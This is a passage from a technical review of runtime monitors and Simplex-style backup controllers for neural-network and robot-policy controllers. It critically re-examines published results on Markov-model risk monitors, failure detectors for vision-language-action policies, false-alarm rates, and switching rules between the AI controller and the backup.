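| Cruise control, network 1 | 51.1% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 63.6% |
| Cruise control, network 2 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 81.6% | 69.2% |
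| Fuel control, network 1 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 66.6% |
| Fuel control, network 2 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 60.4% |
| Chemical reactor, DDPG | 83.6% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Chemical reactor, TD3 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

Safety rose for five controllers, stayed the same for two and fell for two. Xie and colleagues write that both safety and performance increased in five experiments, but in their table both increased in only three. The other two they counted seem to be the DDPG cruise controller and the TD3 reactor controller, whose safety scores did not change.

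Only the cruise-control rows can show a conflict between safety and performance. In fuel control, both measures are based on how far the engine's air-to-fuel ratio strays from its reference value, with a limit of 2% for safety and 1.6% for performance. The reactor's two measures also set different limits on a single error. In these systems, anything that improves one score will usually improve the other. The evidence that Mosaic can improve safety without reducing performance therefore comes from two cruise controllers. With TD3, the share of unsafe steps fell from 14.6% to 7.6% while the speed score rose slightly, and with SAC it fell from 7.0% to 4.4%. These are useful gains, although both systems still violated the safe distance more often than the conventional controller did alone (2.6% of steps).

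The largest improvement was with network 1, where the safety score rose from 51.1% to 97.5% and the speed score fell from 91.0% to 63.6%. The conventional controller alone scores 97.4% and 64.8%, so an engineer could have had about the same result by removing the neural network. With network 2, the system kept a little more speed than the conventional controller, 69.2% against 64.8%, at almost the same level of safety.

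A mismatch between the model's labels and the safety score may explain why network 1 lost so much speed. The score requires the gap to be at least the safe distance, but the labels add a braking allowance of 1.4 s of travel. In the MathWorks model, the safe distance is 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel, which is 45 m at 25 m/s. If Mosaic uses that formula, its labels treat any gap under 80 m as unsafe at that speed. The conventional controller aims only for the safe distance, so behind a slow car it would settle at about 45 m, which the model labels unsafe. Each new check could then keep the conventional controller in control. This can't be the whole explanation, since SAC and TD3 kept speed scores about 30 points above the conventional controller's under the same rule.

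In fuel control, the conventional controller was worse than the networks. It scored 71.8% on safety and 61.4% on performance when used alone, so each switch put a weaker controller in charge. Xie and colleagues give this as the main reason for the poor results. Their explanation fits network 1, where the combined system scored between its two controllers. But with network 2, the combined system scored 70.0% on safety and 60.4% on performance, slightly below both the network and the conventional controller. Switching itself may have disturbed the engine, or the difference may be due to chance.

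The fuel-control labels also use a different limit from the safety score, but here the limit is too loose. They tolerate a deviation of 10%, five times what the score allows, so the monitor isn't designed to detect most of the violations that the score counts. This makes the size of the losses puzzling. Network 1 alone stayed within 2% on 84.5% of steps, so a monitor for 10% deviations should rarely have intervened. Yet with the monitor, the network's safety score fell two thirds of the way to the conventional controller's. False alarms could explain this, and so could the time between checks. If a takeover lasts until the next check, a single alarm puts the weaker conventional controller in charge for 5 s of a 30 s run.

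All of these scores measure the monitor and the backup together. A monitor that raised an alarm at every check would have scored about 97% on safety in cruise control, and a flawless one could have made fuel control worse. Judging the predictions themselves would require knowing how many alarms came before real violations and how many were false. The reactor's perfect scores may likewise reflect only how good its conventional controller is, since there is no score for that controller alone.

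### The cost of a query

Xie and colleagues conclude that the monitoring overhead is negligible. A query took about 0.1 s and a whole simulation run took 35.8 s on average, and the ratio of query time to simulation time ranged from 0.06% to 3% for individual controllers. But simulation time depends on the simulator. The lowest ratio belongs to a fuel-control system that took 156 s to simulate 30 s of operation, and a slower simulator would have lowered it further. The comparison also seems to count only one query per run, since the query time is about the same for runs of 30 s and 50 s. A 50 s cruise-control run has about ten queries, which take about 1 s in total, or 13% of the 7.7 s that the fastest cruise simulation took.

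On a real machine, the query time should be compared with the control step. A query takes 0.1 s on a fast laptop, as long as one step of the MathWorks model. In the running example, the gap shrinks by 0.5 m in that time. This delay is tolerable once every 5 s, but makes it hard to run the query at every step, which would be the natural way to eliminate the 4 s gaps between predictions.

Because the model stays the same during operation, engineers could easily avoid this by calculating the answer for every cell in advance. The monitor would then only have to find the current cell and look up its answer in a table of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

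### When the monitor cannot see the state

Mosaic depends on knowing which cell the system is in. A monitor that relies on cameras or radar often has to infer the state from noisy readings. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows how to calculate risk in this case. In its example, an aircraft on its final approach tracks a maintenance vehicle that may cross the runway. The aircraft's vision system sometimes reports the vehicle in the wrong place, though less often as the aircraft gets closer, and the monitor has to decide from the sequence of reports whether the aircraft should abort the landing.

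Each hidden state *s* has a known risk *r*(*s*), such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. The risk after a sequence of observations is the average of these risks, weighted by how likely each state is given the observations:

risk(observations) = max over all choices of Σ *P*(*s* | observations) × *r*(*s*)

Suppose that, given the reports so far, there is a 70% probability that the vehicle is beside the runway, where the risk is 1%, and a 30% probability that it is on the runway, where the risk is 60%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60%, or 18.7%.

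The formula takes a maximum because the vehicle's driver also makes decisions, such as whether to wait or cross, for which no probabilities are available. Junges and colleagues assume the decisions that give the highest risk. Mosaic's query is usually read the opposite way, with the safest choice determining the result.

These unknown decisions make the calculation hard. When every event has a probability, the monitor can keep one probability distribution over the states and update it with each observation. With unknown decisions, it needs a separate distribution for each possible sequence of decisions, and their number can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues avoid this by copying the model once for each observation, linking the copies in order, and using model checking to find the highest probability of danger among the paths that fit the observations. The time this takes grows only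 polynomially.

### Using probability intervals to stay cautious

Their method requires a model with known probabilities. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the model from simulated runs, as Mosaic does, but also track how uncertain each probability is. They use an interval hidden Markov model, in which each transition has a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 30%, instead of a single value. "Hidden" means that the monitor receives observations rather than states.

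Skurka and colleagues compare their monitor with an ideal one, which uses the true probabilities but has access only to the observations. The ideal monitor still makes mistakes, because the same observations can come from a safe situation or a dangerous one. A cautious monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor. They obtain one by considering every model whose probabilities fit within the intervals and reporting the highest risk that any of them gives. If the true model is among them, the reported risk can't be too low, though it will usually be somewhat too high because the true model is rarely the worst one that fits.

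They illustrate this with a model of three states. The monitor observes blue in the starting state and orange in the other two, one of which is unsafe. It calculates the risk one step ahead. From the starting state, the highest probability of moving to the unsafe state is 30%, so the risk after a single blue observation is 30%. The risk is 0% in the safe orange state and 100% in the unsafe one. After blue and then orange, the system must have left the starting state, but the observations don't show which orange state it is in.

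If the system always leaves the starting state after one step, the highest risk for this sequence is still 30%. Suppose instead that one model that fits the intervals gives a 50% chance of staying, 20% of moving to the safe orange state and 30% of moving to the unsafe one. The orange observation rules out staying, so in this model the probability of the unsafe state is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 60%, and the monitor would report at least that risk.

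To learn the intervals, the engineer starts by allowing almost any probability for every possible transition, then narrows the intervals using data from new runs. Suppose a transition has an interval of 10% to 90%, weighted as 10 observations, and in new runs the system leaves the state 90 times, 27 of them by this transition. The lower end becomes (10 × 0.1 + 27) / 100, or 28%, and the upper end becomes (10 × 0.9 + 27) / 100, or 36%. With only 5 new observations, 2 of them of this transition, the interval would be 20% to 73%. If new data contradict an old interval, the method gives the old interval less weight.

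Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, if the model has the right states, but they do not prove that the intervals contain the true values for a finite number of runs. In the example with 90 observations, the interval is 28% to 36%, but given ordinary sampling error, the true probability could easily be 25% or 40%. Tests are therefore needed to show whether a learned monitor is cautious in practice.

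Random simulation mostly revisits common situations, so Skurka and colleagues added a step, called conformance-testing-based refinement, that directs new runs to where the risk estimates are too imprecise. It generates test sequences of observations and calculates the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow for each. If the average difference is too large, the system simulates more runs from states that fit the sequences with large differences, updates the intervals and tests again. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

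### How the interval monitor performed

The test systems were a board game, a robot tracking another robot, and the aircraft approach, with 101 to 21,520 states. All of them are Markov models, so Skurka and colleagues could calculate the ideal monitor's outputs and compare the learned monitors against them, usually on 500 test sequences and across 10 repetitions.

They chose two alternatives that learn to predict risk directly from data without building a model. One was a simple regression. The other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, but its design differed from that of the STL monitors above. Excluding the largest aircraft models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold in all but one test system, and it raised only slightly more false alarms. The regression followed the ideal monitor poorly, and the conformal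 monitor was much less accurate.

The comparison gives the interval monitor two advantages. Its learner receives a list of the system's states and possible transitions, while the alternatives do not. Skurka and colleagues also point out that the conformal method was designed for deterministic systems, while all of the test systems involve a good deal of chance. The results are good evidence for using knowledge of a system's structure when engineers have it, but weaker evidence against model-free monitors in general.

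A comparison with an ordinary hidden Markov model is more informative because it isolates the effect of the intervals. The ordinary model uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, much as Mosaic does. In one version of the robot task, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, though mostly by a small amount. The interval monitor almost always overestimated the risk.

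In a simplified version of the robot task, directed simulation produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference in the smallest aircraft model.

In one version of the robot task, the interval monitor took 20 ms per risk estimate, which would fit within a 0.1 s control step. The ordinary model took 1.8 ms and the regression took 0.003 ms. Scale is a bigger problem. The largest aircraft model did not finish within 12 hours. For a model half its size, and for a simplified version of the largest one, every method produced risk estimates far from the ideal monitor's. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that dangerous runs were too rare in these models. Real systems with AI controllers are likely to be even larger, and their violations may be just as rare.

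### Situations that the simulation never visited

Any model learned from simulation leaves out situations that the simulation never reached. Mosaic's grid has 1,000 cells, but the finished model for the DDPG cruise controller has only 376 states. Refinement can only add states, so at least 624 cells contained no recorded state in 20,000 runs. Many of these cells probably stand for physically impossible combinations, but the model has no information to separate them from cells that stand for rare situations. Xie and colleagues give no rule for what the monitor should do if the system enters an empty cell. Such a cell has no label or transitions, so the safety query cannot be evaluated there.

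Cells with very little data are harder to notice, because the model still returns a probability for them. If the runs passed through a cell three times and the next state was safe each time, counting gives a 0% probability of moving to an unsafe cell, the same as after 3,000 safe passages. But with only three passages, the true probability could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The monitor's estimates are therefore least reliable in rare situations, where the AI controller also has the least experience.

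To test this weakness, Skurka and colleagues built a system with 15 sections that random runs seldom reach. The ordinary hidden Markov model rated some high-risk sequences there as low-risk. The interval monitor overestimated the risk because it had too few observations to narrow its intervals. A transition from a state that no run has visited keeps its initial interval of almost 0 to almost 100%, so if it leads to danger, the monitor rates danger as nearly certain. This is a sensible default where a false alarm does little harm, but with a model like the DDPG one, it could trigger an alarm in most of the grid.

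The interval monitor can do this only for states and transitions that the engineer has listed. To test what happens when the model lacks relevant information, Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner. In the board game, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk for some sequences, though fewer than the ordinary model did. More data wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the proof of convergence assumes that the model has the right states. An interval represents uncertainty about how often a known transition occurs, so a model with a missing variable can have narrow intervals and still be wrong.

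Mosaic deliberately discards information by reducing each state to three numbers, so two situations that differ only in the discarded information fall in the same cell. If the simulation visited one thousands of times and never the other, both still count as familiar. For example, a car on a wet road may have the same gap and speeds as one on a dry road. It would then fall in a well-visited cell whose transition probabilities reflect dry-road braking.

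As with conformal monitors, switching to the backup can take the system into situations that runs of the AI controller alone do not cover. At the next check, the monitor has to decide whether to return control, possibly from a cell that the AI controller never reached in simulation. If it treats such cells as unsafe, the backup may stay in charge indefinitely, but if it treats them as safe, it returns control to the AI controller in an untested situation.

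## Detecting failure from the AI controller's inputs and internal signals

The monitors described so far check whether a quantity in the plant, such as a gap or an altitude, stays within a limit. This approach doesn't suit a robot arm that folds a rope from camera images, because no short formula over sensor readings separates a good fold from a bad one. Engineers can instead monitor the AI controller itself, looking for signs of trouble in its inputs, planned actions or hidden activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network).

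Most recent work of this kind concerns generative policies, which include many VLA policies. A generative policy samples its actions from a learned distribution, so the same image can lead to different motions. It usually plans a short sequence of future actions (an "action chunk"), carries out the first few, and then plans again.

The studies below count a run as failed if the robot does not complete its task in time, whether or not it causes harm. A robot that stalls in front of a box has failed, and one that knocks over a glass and then closes the box has succeeded. The detection rates below are therefore for task failures, not safety violations, and a false alarm is an alarm in a run that ended in success.

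### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far the current input is from the training or calibration data. One way is to train a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. Another is to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and measure the distance to the nearest familiar examples. Both methods measure novelty, so they help with safety only if the controller is more likely to fail on novel inputs.

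*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tested this on two simulated robots that close a box together. Their controller was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training data and in 41% of runs with boxes of other sizes. Three distance monitors, each with a different image encoder, raised an alarm in every run with boxes of other sizes, whether the robots succeeded or failed.

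With familiar boxes, the distance monitor that used the policy's own encoder caught only 25% of the failures. The other two caught all of them, but more than twice as late as the best method. So a strange input can be harmless, and a run can fail while its inputs still look ordinary. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a failure. When a robot pours coffee beans into a bowl, some may spill by chance even though the robot's actions are normal, and the spilled beans take up only a small part of the image.

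Novelty can still help detect failure when the two coincide. In Agia's test with a T-shaped block that the robot had to push into place, a distance monitor did well. But novelty becomes a less reliable sign of failure when the robot gets a new task. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 50%. Two monitors of image novelty scored 88% and 87% when their training data covered all the tasks, and 67% and 66% on tasks left out of it.

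A monitor can also check the operating conditions rather than the network or its input. For example, an aircraft might land by camera, using software approved for daylight and at least 5 km of visibility. Fog would trigger a monitor of those conditions even if the runway were still clear in the image. Dirt on the lens would trigger only a monitor of the input. A taxiway that resembles the runway might trigger neither, and a monitor of the network's output could also miss the error if the network tracked the taxiway steadily. An engineer could score the conditions monitor on whether it detects visibility below 5 km, and the input monitor on whether it detects images unlike the training data. Both could score perfectly and still miss the taxiway. A fair comparison would score every monitor on whether it detects errors in the runway position, since those errors endanger the landing.

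### Inconsistent plans and lack of progress

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. One, STAC, compares successive plans. If a robot plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and plans again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit it.

Two sampled plans can differ by chance, so STAC samples a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the two batches. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, which limits false alarms to about 5% of new successful runs from the same distribution.

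In the box test, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. With unusual boxes, it flagged 7% of the successful runs, while the distance monitors flagged all of them. Its alarms came on average 7.2 s after the start of the run with familiar boxes and 14.7 s with unusual ones, but these times don't show how long before a failure the alarms came. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

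The running total also tends to raise alarms late. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed run continues to the time limit and keeps adding to its total. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared running totals with totals over a short recent window, and found that running totals were more accurate but much slower to detect failure. The paper concluded that running totals identify failed runs mainly by their length.

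A robot can also follow a wrong plan consistently, and STAC caught only 44% of the failures in which the robot stalled, drifted away or otherwise made no progress. Sentinel's other part covers these with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images and video. It receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and answers whether the robot is failing. An alarm from either part stops the run. Together, the two parts caught 93% of these failures, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

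The vision-language model is slow. GPT-4o took 14 s on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than one that swings about. The model also needs the video, because GPT-4o declared every run in the box test a failure when given only a single image. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller vision-language model that answered in 2.3 s. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, was 71%. A small network that read the robot policy's activations reached 84% in a thousandth of a second.

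On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. STAC's accuracy depends heavily on the policy. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran it on π0.5, an open VLA model, its AUROC was 48%, no better than guessing.

### Requiring two signs at once

FIPER, the method of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the inputs are unfamiliar and the planned actions are also uncertain. Its premise is that a policy can often handle unfamiliar inputs, and that brief uncertainty is normal even in a successful run.

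To measure novelty, FIPER feeds the policy's image embedding to two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on successful runs. Their outputs match closely on inputs similar to those runs and differ more on unfamiliar ones.

To estimate uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter over the possible actions. Entropy is more informative than variance. If a robot could equally well pick up either of two blocks, half its plans will go to each, so the variance is large, but the plans form two tight clusters and the entropy stays fairly low. If the robot has no clear preference among actions, its plans scatter widely and the entropy is high. In Agia's box test, a monitor based on variance caught only 26% of the failures.

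Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with diffusion policies and the related flow-matching policies on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking them, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. FIPER needs only successful runs for training, 50 per simulated task and 10 per real one. It caught 91% of the failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum run time, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best on these same tasks, so results on new tasks could be worse.

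With a stricter threshold, FIPER caught 72% of the failures, had a false-alarm rate of 16%, and raised its alarms at 47% of the maximum time. This threshold has a proven limit on the false-alarm rate, set at values from 1% to 10%. The measured rate can exceed the limit because the proof covers only successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, and the tests included successful runs under changed conditions. FIPER also used the same runs to train the novelty networks and to calibrate the thresholds, which violates an assumption of the proof.

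Requiring both signs reduces false alarms. A version that accepted either sign caught 93% of the failures at its best setting but flagged 57% of the successes. Römer and colleagues also compared successes in unfamiliar conditions with failures in familiar ones. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for the familiar failures, so they measure more than how unfamiliar the conditions are. Still, with a 35% false-alarm rate, many individual runs are misclassified.

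### Reading the policy's hidden activations

A policy's activations may show signs of coming failure before its actions do. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) looks for these signs with a small network called a probe. At each step, the probe reads the activations just before the policy's final layer and outputs a risk score. Engineers train the probe on successful and failed runs, without changing the policy. This description comes from *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which extends SAFE.

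SAFE compares the score with a threshold that varies over the run, because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be a bad sign at the start. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful calibration runs at that moment, plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin for a chosen false-alarm rate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested SAFE on 600 simulated runs of π0.5 across six tasks, half of them failures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a version with a memory of earlier steps detected 72% of the failures, on average 53% of the way through the run. A version without memory detected 77%, but later, on average 75% of the way through. New tasks are harder for SAFE too. On a real arm that handled cubes, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy for the version without memory of 99% on tasks it had trained on and 80% on new tasks.

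### Locating the moment of failure

SAFE's training data label every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot works normally for 20 s and then drops a cup in the last 5 s, 80% of those labels are wrong. Park and colleagues avoid this without extra labels by training their detector to score at least one step of a failed run higher than every step of a successful one. The detector can then learn which step matters. On new tasks, this raised balanced accuracy from 78% to 83% for the VLA policy OpenVLA, and from 80% to 89% for π0, a predecessor of π0.5.

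In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) use labels for individual steps. They went through 500 simulated runs for each of three VLA policies and marked when the robot first clearly went off course, for example by missing an object or getting stuck, as well as any recoveries. These labels change what counts as a false alarm. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the task, an alarm at the drop is false when judged by the outcome of the run, but correct when judged by the label for that step.

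Such labels take a lot of work to produce, so FailureSpot uses few of them. It first trains the detector on rough labels computed from the actions, with inconsistent plans and large movements counted as signs of failure. A person then labels the runs on which the detector's predictions are least certain, up to 15% of the runs from the training tasks.

The rough labels are poor on their own. For π0, a detector trained only on them had an average AUROC of 34% for individual steps, so it usually ranked normal steps as more dangerous than failing ones. This may be because a robot that has stopped makes no large movements and therefore gets a low danger label. With the human labels added, the AUROC for π0 on new tasks was 90% for individual steps and 82% for whole runs, compared with 77% and 68% for SAFE.

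For OpenVLA, the result for whole runs on new tasks was only 50% to 56%, depending on the type of network. SAFE reached 55% to 57%, but Park and colleagues had found a balanced accuracy of up to 78% for it with the same policy and task suite. Ma and colleagues trained SAFE on only 90 runs from three tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A published score for one of these detectors is a poor guide to how it will perform after training on different data.

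At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm came slightly before the average moment of failure. This is closer to a real warning time than a share of the run is, but it compares two averages. If half the alarms came 10 s too early, when nothing was wrong, and half came 5 s after the failure, the average alarm would still come before the average failure.

### Robustness to changed conditions

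SAFE's threshold is based on the assumption that operation resembles calibration. SAFECAST, the extension by Rajaprakash and colleagues, widens the calibration data by adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, then running the policy again. It uses the new runs to train the probe and set the threshold. For π0 on a real arm, this added 32 training runs to the original 44.

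Each detector's score is its average F1 over thresholds from strict to loose. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The tests included new objects, clutter and changed lighting.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
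| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row, but for π0 on the real robot, raising an alarm in every run would have given a higher F1 than either detector. This is partly a flaw of F1, which ignores successful runs where a detector correctly raises no alarm. About 58% of the π0 real-robot runs failed, so a constant alarm would be right in most of them. But the detectors were also weak. At the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which implies that it caught roughly one in ten failures, and SAFECAST's was 0.30, which implies roughly one in five.

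When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled a wider range of changes in the calibration set, including lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They also note that the wider set does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

### Cheap progress probes

Bhardwaj and colleagues use activations to estimate progress instead of risk. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear formula that predicts this number from the activations. During operation, the monitor compares the estimate with the fraction that should remain at that time:

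score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 20 s on average, 25% of the task should remain after 15 s. A probe estimate of 50% remaining then gives a score of +0.25, which means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor needs no failed runs, and the probe takes about 0.03 ms per step, compared with 550 ms for a large model that judges progress from video.

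On the same 600 runs of π0.5 used to test SAFE, the probe caught 64% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alarms came on average 60% of the way through the run. The probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through, and only 19% by the halfway point.

The score also rises with time even if the probe learns nothing about the task. After 30 s in the example, the expected fraction is −0.5, so any estimate above zero gives a score of more than 0.5. A timer that raises an alarm when a run takes unusually long would catch some of the same failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include such a timer in their comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the activations.

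They also tested the probe on a real arm with six tasks and 20 runs per task. They report an average AUROC of 78% for judging individual moments, higher than every other method. But the probe's six task scores in their table average only 72%, and the scores for a method that measures novelty in the activations average 76%, not the reported 69%. Pooling the runs before calculating the score could explain the difference. The probe scored 87% on stacking blocks but only 26% on pouring coffee beans, where the robot can be on schedule while the beans land on the table.

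### When failures are rare

In all of these tests, many runs fail, often about half. A robot in regular use should fail far less often, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that a detector catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 successes, so 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. If half the runs had failed, as in a typical test set, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

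The same calculation for the detectors above gives the following shares.

| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if 50% of runs fail | Correct alarms if 1% of runs fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel, closing a box | 100% | 13% | 88% | 7% |
| FIPER, five tasks | 91% | 35% | 72% | 3% |
| SAFE with memory, π0.5 | 72% | 5% | 94% | 13% |
| Progress probe, π0.5 | 64% | 5% | 93% | 11% |

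The rows come from different policies and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The values in the last column also hold only if the detection and false-alarm rates are the same in regular use as in the tests. False alarms might be rarer in regular use if conditions are more familiar.

AUROC and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common failures are, so a detector can score well on both and still have this problem. Catching more failures would hardly help, because even if the example detector caught all of them, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%, close to the break-even rate that *RESCUE* calculated for VLA monitors. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful runs without a false alarm, far more than the 10 in Sentinel's test with the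 chair.

A second check after each alarm could reduce false alarms. If an independent detector with the same error rates examined the 590 alarms in the example, it would confirm 90 of the 95 correct ones and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The second check would also add a delay and miss a few more failures. The gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes, but detectors that read the same images or activations are likely to be wrong about many of the same runs.

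## Handing control to a backup controller

An alarm from any of the monitors described so far can trigger a switch to a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, this switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the plant safe.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s to make upgrades of control software safer. Engineers wanted to try new software on a running plant, where a bug could cause an accident. They kept the old, proven controller ready to take over if the new one brought the plant too close to danger. Bugs in the new software then could not endanger the plant, as long as the old controller and the switch worked. An AI controller poses the same problem, since it may perform better but nobody can prove that it is safe.

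### When the backup has to take over

A Simplex system has an AI controller, a backup controller and a monitor that decides which one is in control. The monitor's decision depends on the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region as the largest set that contains only safe states and that the plant never leaves while the backup is in control.

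At each control step, the monitor predicts the state that the AI controller's proposed action would produce. If that state is in the recovery region, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over from the current state, which is still in the region because the previous action passed the same check. A system that starts in the region therefore stays safe whatever the AI controller proposes, as long as the predictions are correct.

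In the running example, the car approaches a slower one at 5 m/s, and the gap must stay at or above 20 m. Suppose that the backup brakes at 2.5 m/s² until the speeds match. It needs 2 s to remove the speed difference, and the gap shrinks by 5 m in that time, so it must take over at a gap of 25 m or more. For a speed difference *d* and a delay *t* before the brakes act, the smallest gap for a safe takeover is

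gap = 20 + *d* × *t* + *d*² / (2 × 2.5)

A delay of 0.5 s adds 2.5 m, which raises the limit to 27.5 m.

The limit also depends on the action the AI controller proposes. With a control step of 0.1 s and no delay, a proposal to hold the current speed passes the check if the gap is at least 25.5 m, because the gap shrinks by 0.5 m during the step. A proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² passes only if the gap is at least about 25.9 m, because it also increases the speed difference that the backup would have to remove.

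These figures assume that the monitor checks at every step. From a gap of 40 m, the takeover point comes after 3 s, so a monitor with Mosaic's 5 s interval could miss it. To be safe, that monitor would have to hand over control at any gap below 50 m, so in this example the backup would start braking immediately.

### Computing the recovery region

For simple plants, a formula is enough to determine when the backup must take over. Phan and colleagues tested a small simulated rover whose backup starts by braking as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover stops within 0.2 m, and it must stay at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. Adding 1 cm for parts of an obstacle that stick out between the rover's sensor beams, the backup must take over while the rover is at least 0.41 m away.

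Most plants have no such formula, so engineers compute a smaller region that is guaranteed to lie inside the true one. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step while the backup is in control. Because the number only falls, a plant that starts in the set of states below some value stays in that set. If the set contains no unsafe state, it is a valid recovery region. Engineers usually use quadratic functions, which make the set an ellipsoid, and an ellipsoid often fits the true region badly.

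The computed region should closely match the set of states that the backup can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a region that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the monitor take control from the AI controller too early, in states that the backup could still have handled. Reachability analysis, which computes bounds on all the states that can follow from a set of starting states, gives a closer match. It takes a lot of computing, so engineers usually do it before deployment.

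Another option is to design the backup to have a large region from the start. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, search for a backup with the largest region that fits within the plant's safe limits. They also set a deadline for recovery, because many existing designs guarantee only that the plant recovers eventually. To meet the deadline, the Lyapunov function must fall by at least a fixed fraction at each step. For example, if a quadratic Lyapunov function falls by 20% per step, the deviation from the target state shrinks to 2% of its initial size within 36 steps, or 3.6 s with a control step of 0.1 s.

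### Returning control to the AI controller

The original Simplex architecture left a controller switched off after a failure until a person re-enabled it. This is reasonable for a faulty upgrade, but an AI controller that makes occasional mistakes would stay off after its first one until someone intervened. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, added a way to return control to the AI controller automatically.

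Returning control as soon as the AI controller's next action passes the check causes rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose the backup has matched the speed of the car ahead at a gap of 20 m, but the AI controller's target speed is still 25 m/s. The backup brakes for one step and opens the gap by about a centimeter. The AI controller regains control and accelerates, and within two steps one of its actions fails the check. The car then alternates between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 2.5 m/s² several times a second, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes.

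A margin between the two switching points prevents rapid switching. If the AI controller regains control only at a gap of 35 m, it can drive for about 3 s, including the time it takes to accelerate back to 25 m/s, before the backup has to step in. The backup then needs 7.5 s to rebuild the gap if it drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead. The switching is slower, but it continues as long as the AI controller keeps commanding a speed too high for the traffic. A minimum waiting time before each return to the AI controller has the same limitation.

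Neural Simplex used a distance margin to decide when to return control of the rover to the AI controller. The backup took over 0.41 m from an obstacle when the rover was at top speed, and the AI controller regained control at 0.81 m. For two other systems, the monitor simulated the AI controller for a number of steps and returned control only if the simulation predicted no new takeover. In the car example, a 5 s simulation from a gap of 35 m would predict another takeover, so the backup would stay in control. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor still checks every action after the AI controller regains control.

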